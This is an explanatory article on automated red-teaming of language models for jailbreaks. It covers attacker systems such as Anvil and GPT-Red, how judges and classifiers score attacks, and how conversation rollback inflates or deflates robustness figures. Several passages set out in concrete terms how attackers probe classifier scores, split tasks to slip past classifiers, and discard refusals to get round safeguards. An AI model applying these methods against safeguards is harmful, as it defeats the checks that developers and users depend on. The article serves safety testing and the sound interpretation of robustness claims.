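# Automated red-teaming for jailbreaks: repeated attack rounds, rollback and claims of robustness

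## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the move from human to automated testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, red-team them largely to find jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. At first people did this work by hand. In automated red-teaming, an AI model sends messages to the model under test, reads the replies and tries again, sometimes for thousands of rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an attacking model of that name in July. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, followed in November with Anvil, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 covered in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

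Developers also publish red-teaming results as evidence that a model is safe to release. After launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic stated that government testers, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Similar statements about automated testing may cite hundreds of thousands of attacks. These totals alone are not enough to show what the testers learned about the model. An attack count may refer to single messages or complete attacks, and the target may have been a bare model or one with all its protections switched on. A model with no known universal jailbreak may also have many more limited ones.

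### Safeguards and the ways around them

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses its forty detective novels, and does not want the chatbot to reveal the murderer in any of them. The publisher can train the model to decline questions about the murderer's identity, which is called refusal training. It can add a classifier, a separate model that checks the customer's message or the chatbot's reply and blocks whatever it flags as giving away an ending. It can search the logs afterwards for customers who keep asking, and it can restrict the endings to verified accounts, such as those of reviewers. Together, these measures are the chatbot's safeguards. Anthropic lists the same four kinds for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

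Because the safeguards come in layers, an attacker can get through one and still be stopped by another. A customer may persuade the publisher's model to write the murderer's name but never see it, because the classifier blocks the reply. The customer has then jailbroken the model itself, but not the chatbot as the publisher runs it. News reports of jailbreaks often don't make clear which of the two was broken. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after the release of Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have circumvented its safety layer. The significance of such a claim depends on whether the separate classifiers failed along with the model's own refusals.

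Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so a cautious developer sets them to block more than necessary. The publisher's classifier, for example, might block every question about a novel's last chapter, even one about the weather. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone of probably harmless requests the "safety margin" and sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach beyond it. A jailbreak that reveals only the weather is minor. One that reveals the murderer in a single novel is narrow but harmful, and one that works on novel after novel is universal.

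Even a jailbreak at the mild end of this scale can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the government placed it under export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company was judging its own product, but comparing it with weaker models is a sensible way to test whether an attacker gained anything.

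A "universal" jailbreak is a single method that, with small changes, works on many forbidden requests, but there is no agreed threshold for how many. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's classifier system, requires the method to work reliably on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and to draw out highly detailed harmful information. This definition is based on the needs of a non-expert attempting a long scientific process. Such a person cannot check the answers and needs specific help at almost every step, so a method that works only occasionally is of limited value. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the same definition but reduces it to "a majority of target queries". In the Anvil tests, according to 智东西, a universal jailbreak was a prompt template that worked on several test questions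 after small changes. A method that gave away twenty-five of the publisher's forty endings would meet the two looser definitions and probably fail the strictest.

In a jailbreak the user attacks the safeguards, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user through material that the model reads. For example, a customer might ask the publisher's chatbot to summarise a web page of fan reviews where a stranger has hidden an instruction to send him the customer's home address. OpenAI says such instructions can be hidden in emails, web pages, code repositories and the output of software tools.

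The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters here because some of the best published figures concern prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model it trained to resist GPT‑Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's "direct" prompt injections, a term that its announcement does not define. This very low rate does not measure how easily a user could persuade the same model to give dangerous help. Anvil's published tests were of jailbreaks, aimed at Anthropic's own safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and at those that keep a model's hidden reasoning from its users. Comparing the two systems' success rates would therefore mean little.

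### The parts of a test

Every test of this kind has an attacker model, a target (the model or guarded system under attack) and a judge (the model or person that scores the result). One company can supply all three. Anvil, for instance, runs on Claude and attacks other copies and versions of Claude.

Published figures do not always use the same units of measurement. The publisher might test the third version of its chatbot by picking five novels and setting an automated attacker to work on each of them twice. Each time, the attacker holds forty short conversations with the chatbot and changes its approach after every one. Each conversation has three messages and three replies. The judge reads each conversation and decides whether the chatbot revealed the murderer's name. The units nest as follows.

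| Unit | Meaning | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | All the sessions run against one fixed version of a model and its safeguards | 1 |
| Session | One continuous run of the attacker on one task | 10 |
| Round | One cycle in which the attacker sends something, reads the result and revises its approach | 400 |
| Attempt | One try at a forbidden task that the judge scores as a success or a failure | 400 |
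| Turn | One message to the target and its reply | 1,200 |

If the judge finds the name in four conversations, all about the same novel, the publisher could truthfully report that the attacker succeeded in 1% of attempts or on 20% of tasks. It could also give the size of the test as 400 attempts or 1,200 turns. If the judge scored only the outcome of a whole session, each of the ten sessions would count as one attempt. If the publisher retrained its classifier halfway through, the later sessions would belong to a new campaign because they would face a different target.

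Real tests are much larger. 智东西 reports that in one exercise, Anvil tried to make protected models reveal the reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. It ran about 649 sessions and sent about 132,000 requests, or roughly 200 per session. Human experts on the same problem sent about 2.04 million requests. A request corresponds more or less to a turn, so these figures count messages rather than separate attacks, and many of Anvil's messages only set up a later one.

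### From human testers to automated attackers

Human testers did the first red-teaming. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another, a method Sharma and colleagues credit to them. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that made models comply with forbidden requests. In 2023 and 2024, Chao and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues added attackers that revised their prompts in response to the target model's replies.

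According to an earlier OpenAI post, early automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. As late as January 2025, Sharma and colleagues used automated red-teaming mainly as a source of training data. They gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, had it write new attacks, and trained their classifiers on the results, while people did the main testing of the prototype. Much of the later progress is in what an attacker carries over from one attack to the next. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) distinguishes methods that keep successful prompts, methods that keep an archive of varied attacks, and self-improving methods that keep strategies, memories and tools.

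One practical reason developers wanted better attackers was that they had little time for testing. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to work with its partners to find the major ones and fix them before malicious actors can use them. According to 智东西's account of Anthropic's reasoning, attackers may spend weeks or months on a model after its release, while the developer has only hours or days to test the safeguards beforehand.

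Human testing takes too long to fit into a window of that size. When Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its biology classifiers, they worked for more than seven weeks and 430 hours. 智东西 reports that they found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. The search also seems to take longer as safeguards improve. Against an older set of classifiers, testers working for Cunningham and colleagues found four jailbreaks that drew answers to every test question, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These took 27 hours each on average. Against a newer design, the testers found only one, and it took 100 hours. A single jailbreak is weak evidence of a trend, and the testers reported their own hours. Serious flaws, a somewhat broader category, took 33 hours on average to find in a later and cheaper version of the system.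 Even 27 hours is more than three working days for one person to find one jailbreak.

Slow testing delays results and makes them harder to interpret. If a human team finds nothing in the few days before a release, the developer cannot easily tell whether the safeguards were strong or the search was too short. If an automated attacker does weeks of human work in a day and also finds nothing, it is less likely that the search was too short, though how much less depends on how good the attacker is.

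OpenAI adds that human exercises produce valuable examples of successful attacks, but not in the volume and variety needed to train a model to resist them. An automated attacker can generate such examples during training. It can also repeat a test whenever the safeguards change, which is expensive to do with people. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) likewise describes manual red-teaming in general as slow and costly, with results that can be inconsistent and may miss whole lines of attack. The review's argument rests on the nature of the work, not on measurements, so the hours recorded in Anthropic's tests are better evidence. The review does not conclude that people are unnecessary, and one study it covers, of a hundred generative AI products, found that automation widened the coverage of red-teaming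 but that human oversight remained indispensable.

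## How an attacking agent works through many rounds

In each round, an attacking agent revises its approach based on the last result. This revision seems to matter more than the number of messages the agent sends. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried four families of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Attacks that adapted to the target's replies produced most of the successes, while fixed attacks, which send the same text regardless of the reply, produced almost none.

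### The loop, step by step

Before the first message, the testers choose a task and a threat model. The threat model describes what the person the attacker represents wants, knows and can do. Suppose the publisher of detective novels wants to find out whether a customer could get its chatbot to name the murderer in its latest book. A customer can type messages and read replies, but cannot see the classifier or change the chatbot's instructions. If the publisher were worried about a dishonest employee, it would have to give the attacker more access.

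How much an attack has to get right also depends on the task. In Anvil's biology tests, the target had to give dangerous information, which may take only one good answer. In the cybersecurity tests, as 智东西 describes them, the target had to carry out a complicated task in a simulated environment without setting off a classifier, so a whole series of messages had to get past it.

The attacker then needs an opening approach. It can invent one, take one from a list, or start with an old attack that partly worked. Anvil's operators can suggest openings, such as spreading a request over several turns or making it in a foreign language. Even a poor opening can become an effective attack. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the American and British government bodies that test its models had built an automated system that improved a fairly ineffective jailbreak, step by step, into an effective universal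 one.

The judge scores each reply from the target. A simple judge gives only a yes or a no, but a finer one gives partial credit, which helps the attacker a great deal. Suppose the chatbot reveals that the murderer is a doctor without naming anyone. If the novel has only two doctors, the attacker is close to the answer and should continue in the same direction.

The attacking agent then revises its message. A language model has an advantage over older search programs at this step because it can reason about why a message failed. If the chatbot politely explains that it never gives away endings, the model itself has probably refused, while a reply that breaks off halfway was probably stopped by a classifier. An attacker that can tell these obstacles apart wastes fewer rounds.

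In the cybersecurity tests, Anvil often split a task into smaller parts and looked for a wording of each part that the classifier would let through. Once a wording passed, Anvil went on to the next part. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five attempts in a row to find the boundary between what the classifier blocked and what it allowed. A long session like this is a series of small searches, and the attacker may have to succeed in every one.

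Finally, the attacker needs a rule for when to stop. Usually it stops when it succeeds or when it has used up its attack budget, the limit on the requests, time, money or computing it may use. Stopping at the first success uses less of the budget, but it can hide how bad the problem is. If the publisher counts any clue as a success and the attacker stops once it has learned about the doctor, the publisher may never find out that two more rounds would have produced the name. Testers who want to know about the worst jailbreak have to let the attacker continue after its first success.

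### What the attacker can see

The publisher's chatbot might give customers the same apology whether the model refused a question or the classifier blocked it. Suppose the classifier scores each question from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. The table shows what three attackers with different access would learn from the same three failed questions.

| Question | Reply only | Reply, and whether the classifier blocked the question | Reply, and the classifier's score |
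|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apology | Blocked | 0.97 |
| B | Apology | Blocked | 0.55 |
| C | Apology | Not blocked | 0.20 |

An attacker that sees only the replies can tell that three questions failed. If it also sees which questions the classifier blocked, it can tell that question C got past the classifier and that the model itself refused it. If it sees the scores too, it can tell that question B came close to passing and question A did not.

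Seeing the classifier's score can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose that wording a question involves ten choices with two options each, and that the question passes the classifier only when all ten choices are right. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. An attacker that sees only whether the classifier blocked each version has to try them more or less at random, and will need about 500 tries on average. If every right choice lowers the score a little, an attacker that sees the score can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the right version in at most eleven tries. Real classifiers are less regular than this, but a score still lets the attacker learn something from nearly every failure.

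Developers give testers this kind of help. Anthropic let the government testers see classifier scores as they worked, along with other internal information, and found that deeper access made them more effective. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that sees even more. Atlas is a browser with an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts a prompt injection, and a simulator shows it the agent's full reasoning and every action the agent would take. The attacker can revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, and it regards the access as an advantage its own attacker has over outside attackers.

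Anvil can also probe classifier scores. Anthropic's best earlier system could rewind a conversation but could not probe scores. On a similar attack budget, the earlier system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks (60%) and Anvil completed 118 (95%). The improvement cannot be attributed to the scores alone, because the earlier system also lacked Anvil's tools for exploring complicated strategies.

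Criminals have much more time to attack safeguards than the developer has to test them before a release. Letting the attacking agent see the scores, which no criminal would have, partly makes up for this. It also makes a failed attack more informative, because if an agent that could see the scores found nothing, a similar agent without them would probably have found nothing either.

But a successful attack then becomes harder to interpret. A customer who sees only the chatbot's refusals might never find a jailbreak that took thousands of score readings to discover, but he could copy it if it leaked. So it makes sense to report separately how hard the jailbreak was to find with ordinary access and how well it works for someone who already has it.

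### Anvil: one general model in many sessions

Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic tool called Investigator Agent. It starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack the target and its classifiers in parallel. Within each session, Claude decides what to try next. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and agentic abilities, while traditional testing tools follow a more fixed procedure.

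Running many sessions helps because any one of them may get stuck on an approach that doesn't work. If each session has a 5% chance of success and the sessions are independent, fifty sessions have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. In practice they are not fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to try similar approaches and fail in similar places. Giving the sessions different opening strategies is one way to make their attempts more varied.

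Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The goal concerned classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could reach the goal by January 2027, and declared it complete in October 2026.

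Anthropic compared its system with the best human submissions on eight questions from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Pairing each question with three generations of the classifiers Anthropic had used in its products gave 24 combinations. The system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months of bounty time.

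The result is impressive, but the human results were not very hard to beat. In 430 hours of work on the biology bounty, people found jailbreaks for only four of the eight questions, and only one of those was severe. They achieved little or nothing on the other four, so Anvil could beat them there with a fairly modest jailbreak. The 24 combinations are also less varied than they might seem, because they pair only eight questions with three classifiers from the same company.

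Two other findings make it less likely that Anvil won only because the standard was low or because it sent more messages. For the same number of requests, its jailbreaks were more severe on average than the human ones. Anthropic also compared three of Anvil's universal jailbreaks with the two best candidates from the latest bounty, and Anvil's were more damaging to the safeguards both on average and in the worst case.

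The 430 hours are human work, while the 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time with many sessions running at once, so comparing them does not show how much effort Anvil saved. The times do show that Anvil, unlike a bounty, can finish in the few days before a release.

Anthropic also sampled the attack records of both people and Anvil, and Claude sorted the attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil shared 30 of these, while 18 appeared only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used.

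So people came up with more strategies, though Anvil usually made better use of the ones it had. The exact counts depend on the samples and on how Claude distinguished one strategy from another. Still, a test that relied on Anvil's sample alone would have missed a third of the strategies. Those strategies scored low, but they may still be important, since the government testers' system had turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic could give Anvil the 18 human strategies as starting points and see how much further it gets with them.

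### GPT-Red: an attacker trained against defenders

A Claude session may learn a lot about its target, but that knowledge does not automatically carry over to a separate session. GPT-Red carries its experience from one attack to the next because OpenAI trained the attacking model itself, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries something, receives a reward if it goes well, and becomes more likely to do similar things in future. Atlas's attacker had learned in the same general way. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used self-play, training the attacker and a varied collection of defender models at the same time.

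They practised on a wide range of scenarios, including ones in which an agent uploads a file of credentials, follows fraudulent payment instructions or turns off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

In self-play against prompt injection, the attacker is rewarded when the defender follows the planted instruction. The defender is rewarded when it ignores the instruction and still does what the user asked. In the earlier example, a stranger hid an instruction in a page of fan reviews, hoping that the publisher's chatbot would send him a customer's home address. The attacker would earn its reward if the chatbot sent the address, and the chatbot would earn its reward if it summarised the reviews and ignored the instruction. A chatbot rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse every request to summarise a web page, which would prevent attacks through web pages but make the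 chatbot useless to customers.

Training both sides together also stops the attacker from settling on one trick. Against a fixed defender, the attacker could find a single weakness and keep earning reward by exploiting it. When the defender learns as well, the old trick stops working and the attacker has to look for a new one.

In self-play, the attacker may get better at beating the defenders it trains against but worse at beating other models. It may also stop using an old attack that those defenders have learned to resist, even though the attack would still work on other models. Training against a varied set of defenders makes both problems less likely.

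This design is expensive at the start. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red at the scale of some of its largest post-training runs. In post-training, a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. After training the attacker, the company could use it repeatedly, including to train its own products.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people by replicating a prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the human participants. These figures do not measure how often individual messages worked. GPT-Red had also been trained very heavily in exactly this kind of attack. That hardly matters to a developer choosing between GPT-Red and human testers, since GPT-Red did better in this contest, but the result does not show that GPT-Red would do as well at jailbreaks in biology, for example. Anvil is more flexible, because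 the same general system has worked in biology, in cybersecurity and on hidden reasoning.

### AutoRISE: a search over attack programs

A system called AutoRISE takes a third approach. It searches over programs that generate attacks, instead of searching for a successful message or training a better attacking model.

The publisher could do something similar on a small scale. It would begin with a short program that takes a novel's title and produces a series of questions for the chatbot. The program might choose its second question based on the answer to the first. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software, would try the program on twenty of the forty novels and count the murderers it uncovered. The agent would then edit the code and run it again on the same twenty. If the new version did better, the agent would keep it. Otherwise it would go back to the old one and try a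 different edit.

Each round of this search takes much more work than a round in which an attacker sends one message, because the agent has to test a whole method on many tasks. But the agent also learns whether the method works in general. In an ordinary session, an attacker might find that one novel's ending is easy to extract because of a peculiarity in its plot. A program that depended on this peculiarity would fail on the other nineteen novels and score poorly. The search therefore selects methods that work on many requests, which is what makes a jailbreak universal.

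Testers can also read the finished attack program to see how it works, and run it again when the publisher changes the chatbot. If the program reacts to the chatbot's answers, rerunning it is a harder test than resending a list of old messages. It is still an easier test than a new search, because nobody is improving the program in response to the change.

But the agent may fit the program too closely to the twenty novels it practises on. After hundreds of edits, the code could contain many small adjustments that help only with those books. The publisher should therefore keep the other twenty novels out of the search and use them only for the final test. If the program identifies the murderer in eighteen of the practice novels and five of the others, five out of twenty is the better estimate of how it would do on a new novel.

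### Why the attacker's ability matters

All three designs depend on a language model, so a better model can produce a different result against the same safeguards. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, using attacks that imitated human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a given target, the researchers could predict the success rate from the capability gap between the two models.

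Attack success correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models that was used to measure capability. This fits the idea that jailbreaking a model takes an understanding of persuasion as well as technical knowledge, although a correlation alone cannot prove it.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it ran Anvil on different versions of Claude. In general, the stronger the underlying model, the more often Anvil broke through the target's safeguards.

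The attacking model also has to carry out attacks when asked. Claude's own safeguards can misclassify red-teaming as real misuse. When Anthropic left them on in the attacking model, they blocked as many as 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider building a copy of Anvil on the ordinary, protected version of Claude would therefore have a much weaker attacker than Anthropic has. But they could instead download a model with publicly available weights and remove its safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues warn that the threat to existing systems grows as such models improve.

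A robustness figure therefore depends on both the attacker and the target. Suppose the publisher's attacker succeeds in 1% of attempts, and a year later a better attacker succeeds in 30% of attempts against the same chatbot. The chatbot is no weaker than before. The first figure was correct for the first attacker, but the publisher would have been wrong to assume it held for all attackers.

The attack success rate can also fall for a misleading reason. If the publisher puts a more capable model behind the chatbot but keeps its old attacker, the rate would probably fall, going by the results of Panfilov and colleagues, even if the publisher did nothing else to protect its endings. But customers who want the endings can get better models too. A fair comparison between two generations of a chatbot would therefore include an attacker that has improved as much as attackers outside the company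 have.

The same reasoning applies to human testers. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people's ability to attack models is roughly fixed, so they may become ineffective as models get more capable. If testers in a bounty program found less each year, that would then be weak evidence of better safeguards. The prediction is about the average success of certain kinds of attack, so people could still contribute. Human testers still found 18 strategies that were missing from Anvil's sample.

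The prediction may also fit some safeguards better than others. A more capable chatbot may be better at recognising a trick, but a separate classifier does not automatically improve when the publisher upgrades the chatbot. An attacker whose main obstacle is the classifier might do as well after the upgrade as before.

A published robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacker ran on, what feedback it received, what openings the testers gave it and how large its attack budget was. The figure can also go out of date when a stronger attacker becomes available, even if the target hasn't changed. For example, if Anthropic tests its safeguards with Anvil and then releases a stronger Claude, it has a reason to rerun the test with the new model as the attacker.

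## Conversation rollback and what it does to the result

A robustness figure also depends on whether the attacker can use conversation rollback, as many automated attackers can. When the target refuses a request, the attacker deletes the request and the refusal from the conversation and continues from the point before them.

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After four turns, this history contains four messages, q₁ to q₄, and four replies, r₁ to r₄. If the attacker rolls back one turn, q₄ and r₄ are removed from the history, and the next reply depends only on the first three turns and the new message. The attacker still remembers everything, including the removed turn. *Petri Concepts*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the testing tool Petri, describes the same arrangement, in which the target returns to a checkpoint with no memory of the abandoned branch while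 the attacking model keeps its full record of it.

Suppose a customer spends three turns getting the publisher's chatbot to talk about a novel's suspects, then asks too directly who did it, and the chatbot refuses. Starting a new conversation would discard the three turns of progress along with the refusal, while asking again in the same conversation would leave the refusal in place. Resending exactly the same message would work only if the chatbot happened to answer differently. If the customer instead rolls back to before the refused question and rewords it, the refusal is removed and the earlier progress is kept.

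A refusal left in the conversation matters because a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. *GRAF* (2025) describes an attack that discards refused exchanges, and argues that apologies and safety warnings in the history make further refusals more likely. An attacker can also go back several turns at once. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), when a run has used up its turns without success, an agent picks an earlier turn up to which the target had cooperated, works out what went wrong afterwards, and resumes from there with a new plan.

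Software companies also use "rollback" to mean withdrawing a released version. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was such a withdrawal and is unrelated to conversation rollback.

### Why a few retries make such a difference

Suppose an attack on the publisher's chatbot needs five turns to succeed, each with probability 0.3. An attacker that gives up at the first refusal succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the attacker can instead roll back after a refusal and try each turn up to five times, all five tries at a turn fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The attacker therefore gets through each turn with a probability of about 83%, and through all five with probability (1 − 0.7⁵)⁵, or about 40%.

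Part of this gain comes from sending more messages. The table therefore includes an attacker that may also send 25 messages but must start over after every refusal.

| What the attacker may do | Most messages it can send | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Make one pass and stop at the first refusal | 5 | 0.24% |
| Start afresh after each refusal | 25 | 3.6% |
| Roll back, with up to five tries at each turn | 25 | 40% |
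| Roll back, with the tries divided among the turns in any way | 25 | 91% |

The attacker that starts over needs five successes in a row somewhere among its 25 messages. With rollback, the successes don't have to be consecutive, which explains the increase from 3.6% to 40%. The limit on tries per turn also makes a large difference, as the last row shows.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so each has a 0.3 chance whatever happened before. In practice, a turn that failed once is often a hard one. Suppose that half of all turns are impossible and the other half succeed 60% of the time. The average chance on a first try is still 0.3, but five tries at each turn now give an overall chance of only about 3%, because retries don't help with an impossible turn. On the other hand, if the attacker can use each refusal to improve its next message, later tries are more likely to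 succeed than the first, and the overall chance can be higher than 40%.

The 0.3 could also mean two different things. The chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, in which case someone who copied the five successful messages would succeed only 0.24% of the time. Or the chatbot may always answer a given message in the same way, and 0.3 is the attacker's chance of finding a wording that works. The copied messages would then work every time. Both chatbots would give 40% in the test, but the second has a much more serious problem. Testers can tell them apart by replaying the successful conversation from the beginning several times.

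### Experiments with rollback

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of rollback. In its system, a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content it contains. If the score is not higher than the best so far, the attacker removes the turn from the target's history but keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed. Each run may send the target at most 20 messages, including those the attacker later removes.

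The researchers then tested the attacker with parts of the system removed or replaced. With both rollback and memory, it succeeded within five runs on 51.1% of tasks. Without rollback, it succeeded on 35.6%. With rollback but no memory of the removed turns, it succeeded on 36.1%, barely more than without rollback. When the researchers replaced the attacker's usual notes with the judge's explanation of each failure, the rate rose to 48.3%.

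Removing refusals from the target's conversation history was of little use to an attacker that also kept no record of them. Novikova and colleagues think that such an attacker probably kept sending similar messages, so its attempts were far from independent. Each retry also used up a message that could have moved the conversation forward.

Rolling back too readily also has drawbacks. The attacker discarded about half of the turns it sent, and only 15–21% of those came directly before a turn that it kept. Conversations that scored 80 or more but had not yet succeeded went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. Almost no new reply could beat a score that high, so the attacker used up its remaining retries.

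The percentages are averages over two older targets, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, so they provide little evidence of how a current model with classifiers would perform. But the versions of the attacker faced the same targets, judge and message limit, so the gap between their percentages is good evidence that rollback helps an attacker that can learn from it.

Test frameworks now offer rollback as a standard tool. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) presents a framework built on Petri in which an agent runs existing attack methods and decides when to call a rollback function. Without this function, an attack program may reject a failed message internally and write a better one, but the failed message stays in the target's history. AJAR removes it.

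Dou and Yang ran the X-Teaming attack on 200 harmful tasks, first in its original form and then through AJAR. They allowed seven turns and up to three retries per turn. The original succeeded on 65% of tasks and the AJAR version on 76%. AJAR succeeded on 47 tasks where the original failed, and in 36 of these the agent had rolled back at least once before succeeding. The target, a small Llama model, was set to give the same reply whenever it received the same conversation, so resending a message unchanged would not have helped.

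The 36 cases are weaker evidence for rollback than they appear. An agent meets more refusals on difficult tasks, so it rolls back more often whether or not this helps. The original attack also succeeded on 25 tasks where AJAR failed, so AJAR's advantage did not hold on every task. Running AJAR with rollback switched off would have shown how much of the 11-point gain came from rollback, but Dou and Yang did not include that test.

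Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with its predecessor does not show how much rollback contributed to the results. According to 智东西, Anvil completed 118 of the 124 cybersecurity tasks and the earlier system, which could already roll back conversations, completed 75. Without rollback, the earlier system might have completed 20 tasks or 70. The 43-task gap between the systems does not measure the effect of rollback either, because Anvil had other tools that the earlier system lacked.

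### How to count the discarded branches

Rollback turns a conversation into a tree, and the success rate depends on which parts of the tree the testers count.

| Message | Continues from | Chatbot's reply | In the final conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The start | Refuses | No |
| 2 | The start | Answers | Yes |
| 3 | Message 2 | Refuses | No |
| 4 | Message 2 | Refuses | No |
| 5 | Message 2 | Answers | Yes |
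| 6 | Message 5 | Refuses | No |
| 7 | Message 5 | Names the murderer | Yes |

The final conversation contains messages 2, 5 and 7 and no refusals. If the publisher counts it as the only attempt, the attacker's success rate is one out of one, or 100%. But the tree has five branches, four of which ended in a refusal. If each branch counts as an attempt, the success rate is one out of five, or 20%, for the same attacker, chatbot and messages.

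A publisher that wants its chatbot to look robust would therefore count the branches, while someone selling the attacker would count only final conversations. Counting branches also makes the test look larger, although these five attempts share most of their early messages and so explore less than five separate conversations would. The share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded avoids this problem, because this novel counts as one success either way. That share is more informative when reported with the total number of messages, including discarded ones.

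*TRACE* (2026) points out that turn counts do not measure effort when an attack may backtrack or stay on the same turn. The publisher's final conversation has three turns, but the attacker needed seven messages to produce it.

In a real test, the gap between the messages stored and the messages sent can be much larger. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested ten models on 100 harmful tasks each, using an attack that explores several branches of a conversation at once and drops the unpromising ones. The attack succeeded on 839 of the 1,000 model-task pairs. The stored conversations contain 7,247 messages to the targets, but the attacker sent 31,208 in all. That is about nine messages per success counting only the stored messages, and 37 counting all of them.

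The share of messages discarded also varied by target model. Against Mistral Large 3, which complied almost immediately, the attacker needed about one message per success in both the stored conversations and the full record. Against GPT-OSS 20B, it needed about 13 in the stored conversations and 103 in the full record. Against Kimi K2 Thinking, which resisted on the most tasks, it needed about 41 and 67. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore took more messages per success than GPT-OSS 20B in the stored conversations, but fewer in the full record.

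Testers also have to decide which branch to score. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri to look for misaligned behaviour, a broader category than jailbreaks. They first switched rollback off, so each test had a single branch. They then switched it back on, raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and scored every branch separately. On all three targets, the worst branch was more concerning than the single branch had been. The longer search and the choice of the worst result both contributed to this difference, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. For a dangerous jailbreak, the worst branch is usually the right one to report, as long as the testers also state how many branches they searched.

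Limits on retries can change how two attacks compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks under their original settings, with up to 50 messages, and under a common limit of ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack that relies on repeated backtracking fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards the forbidden request, stayed at about 24%. Several limits were tightened together, so the fall cannot be attributed to the limits on backtracking alone.

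Testers don't have to choose one count and discard the rest. Petri's *Transcripts* describes a log that the program can only add to, so rollbacks and abandoned branches stay on record. Anyone with access to such a log can work out both counts later.

### Whether a real attacker can roll back

Rollback is often easy outside a test. Programs that call a model through an API commonly send the whole conversation with each request, so they can roll back by leaving out the last exchange. Some chat apps also let users edit an earlier message and continue from there. A test that allows rollback is realistic for these products.

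The publisher could instead keep each conversation on its own server and offer no way to edit it. A customer would then have to open a new conversation and repeat the messages that had worked. If the chatbot answered them the same way each time, the attack would have the same 40% chance of success as before, but it could take up to 65 messages instead of 25.

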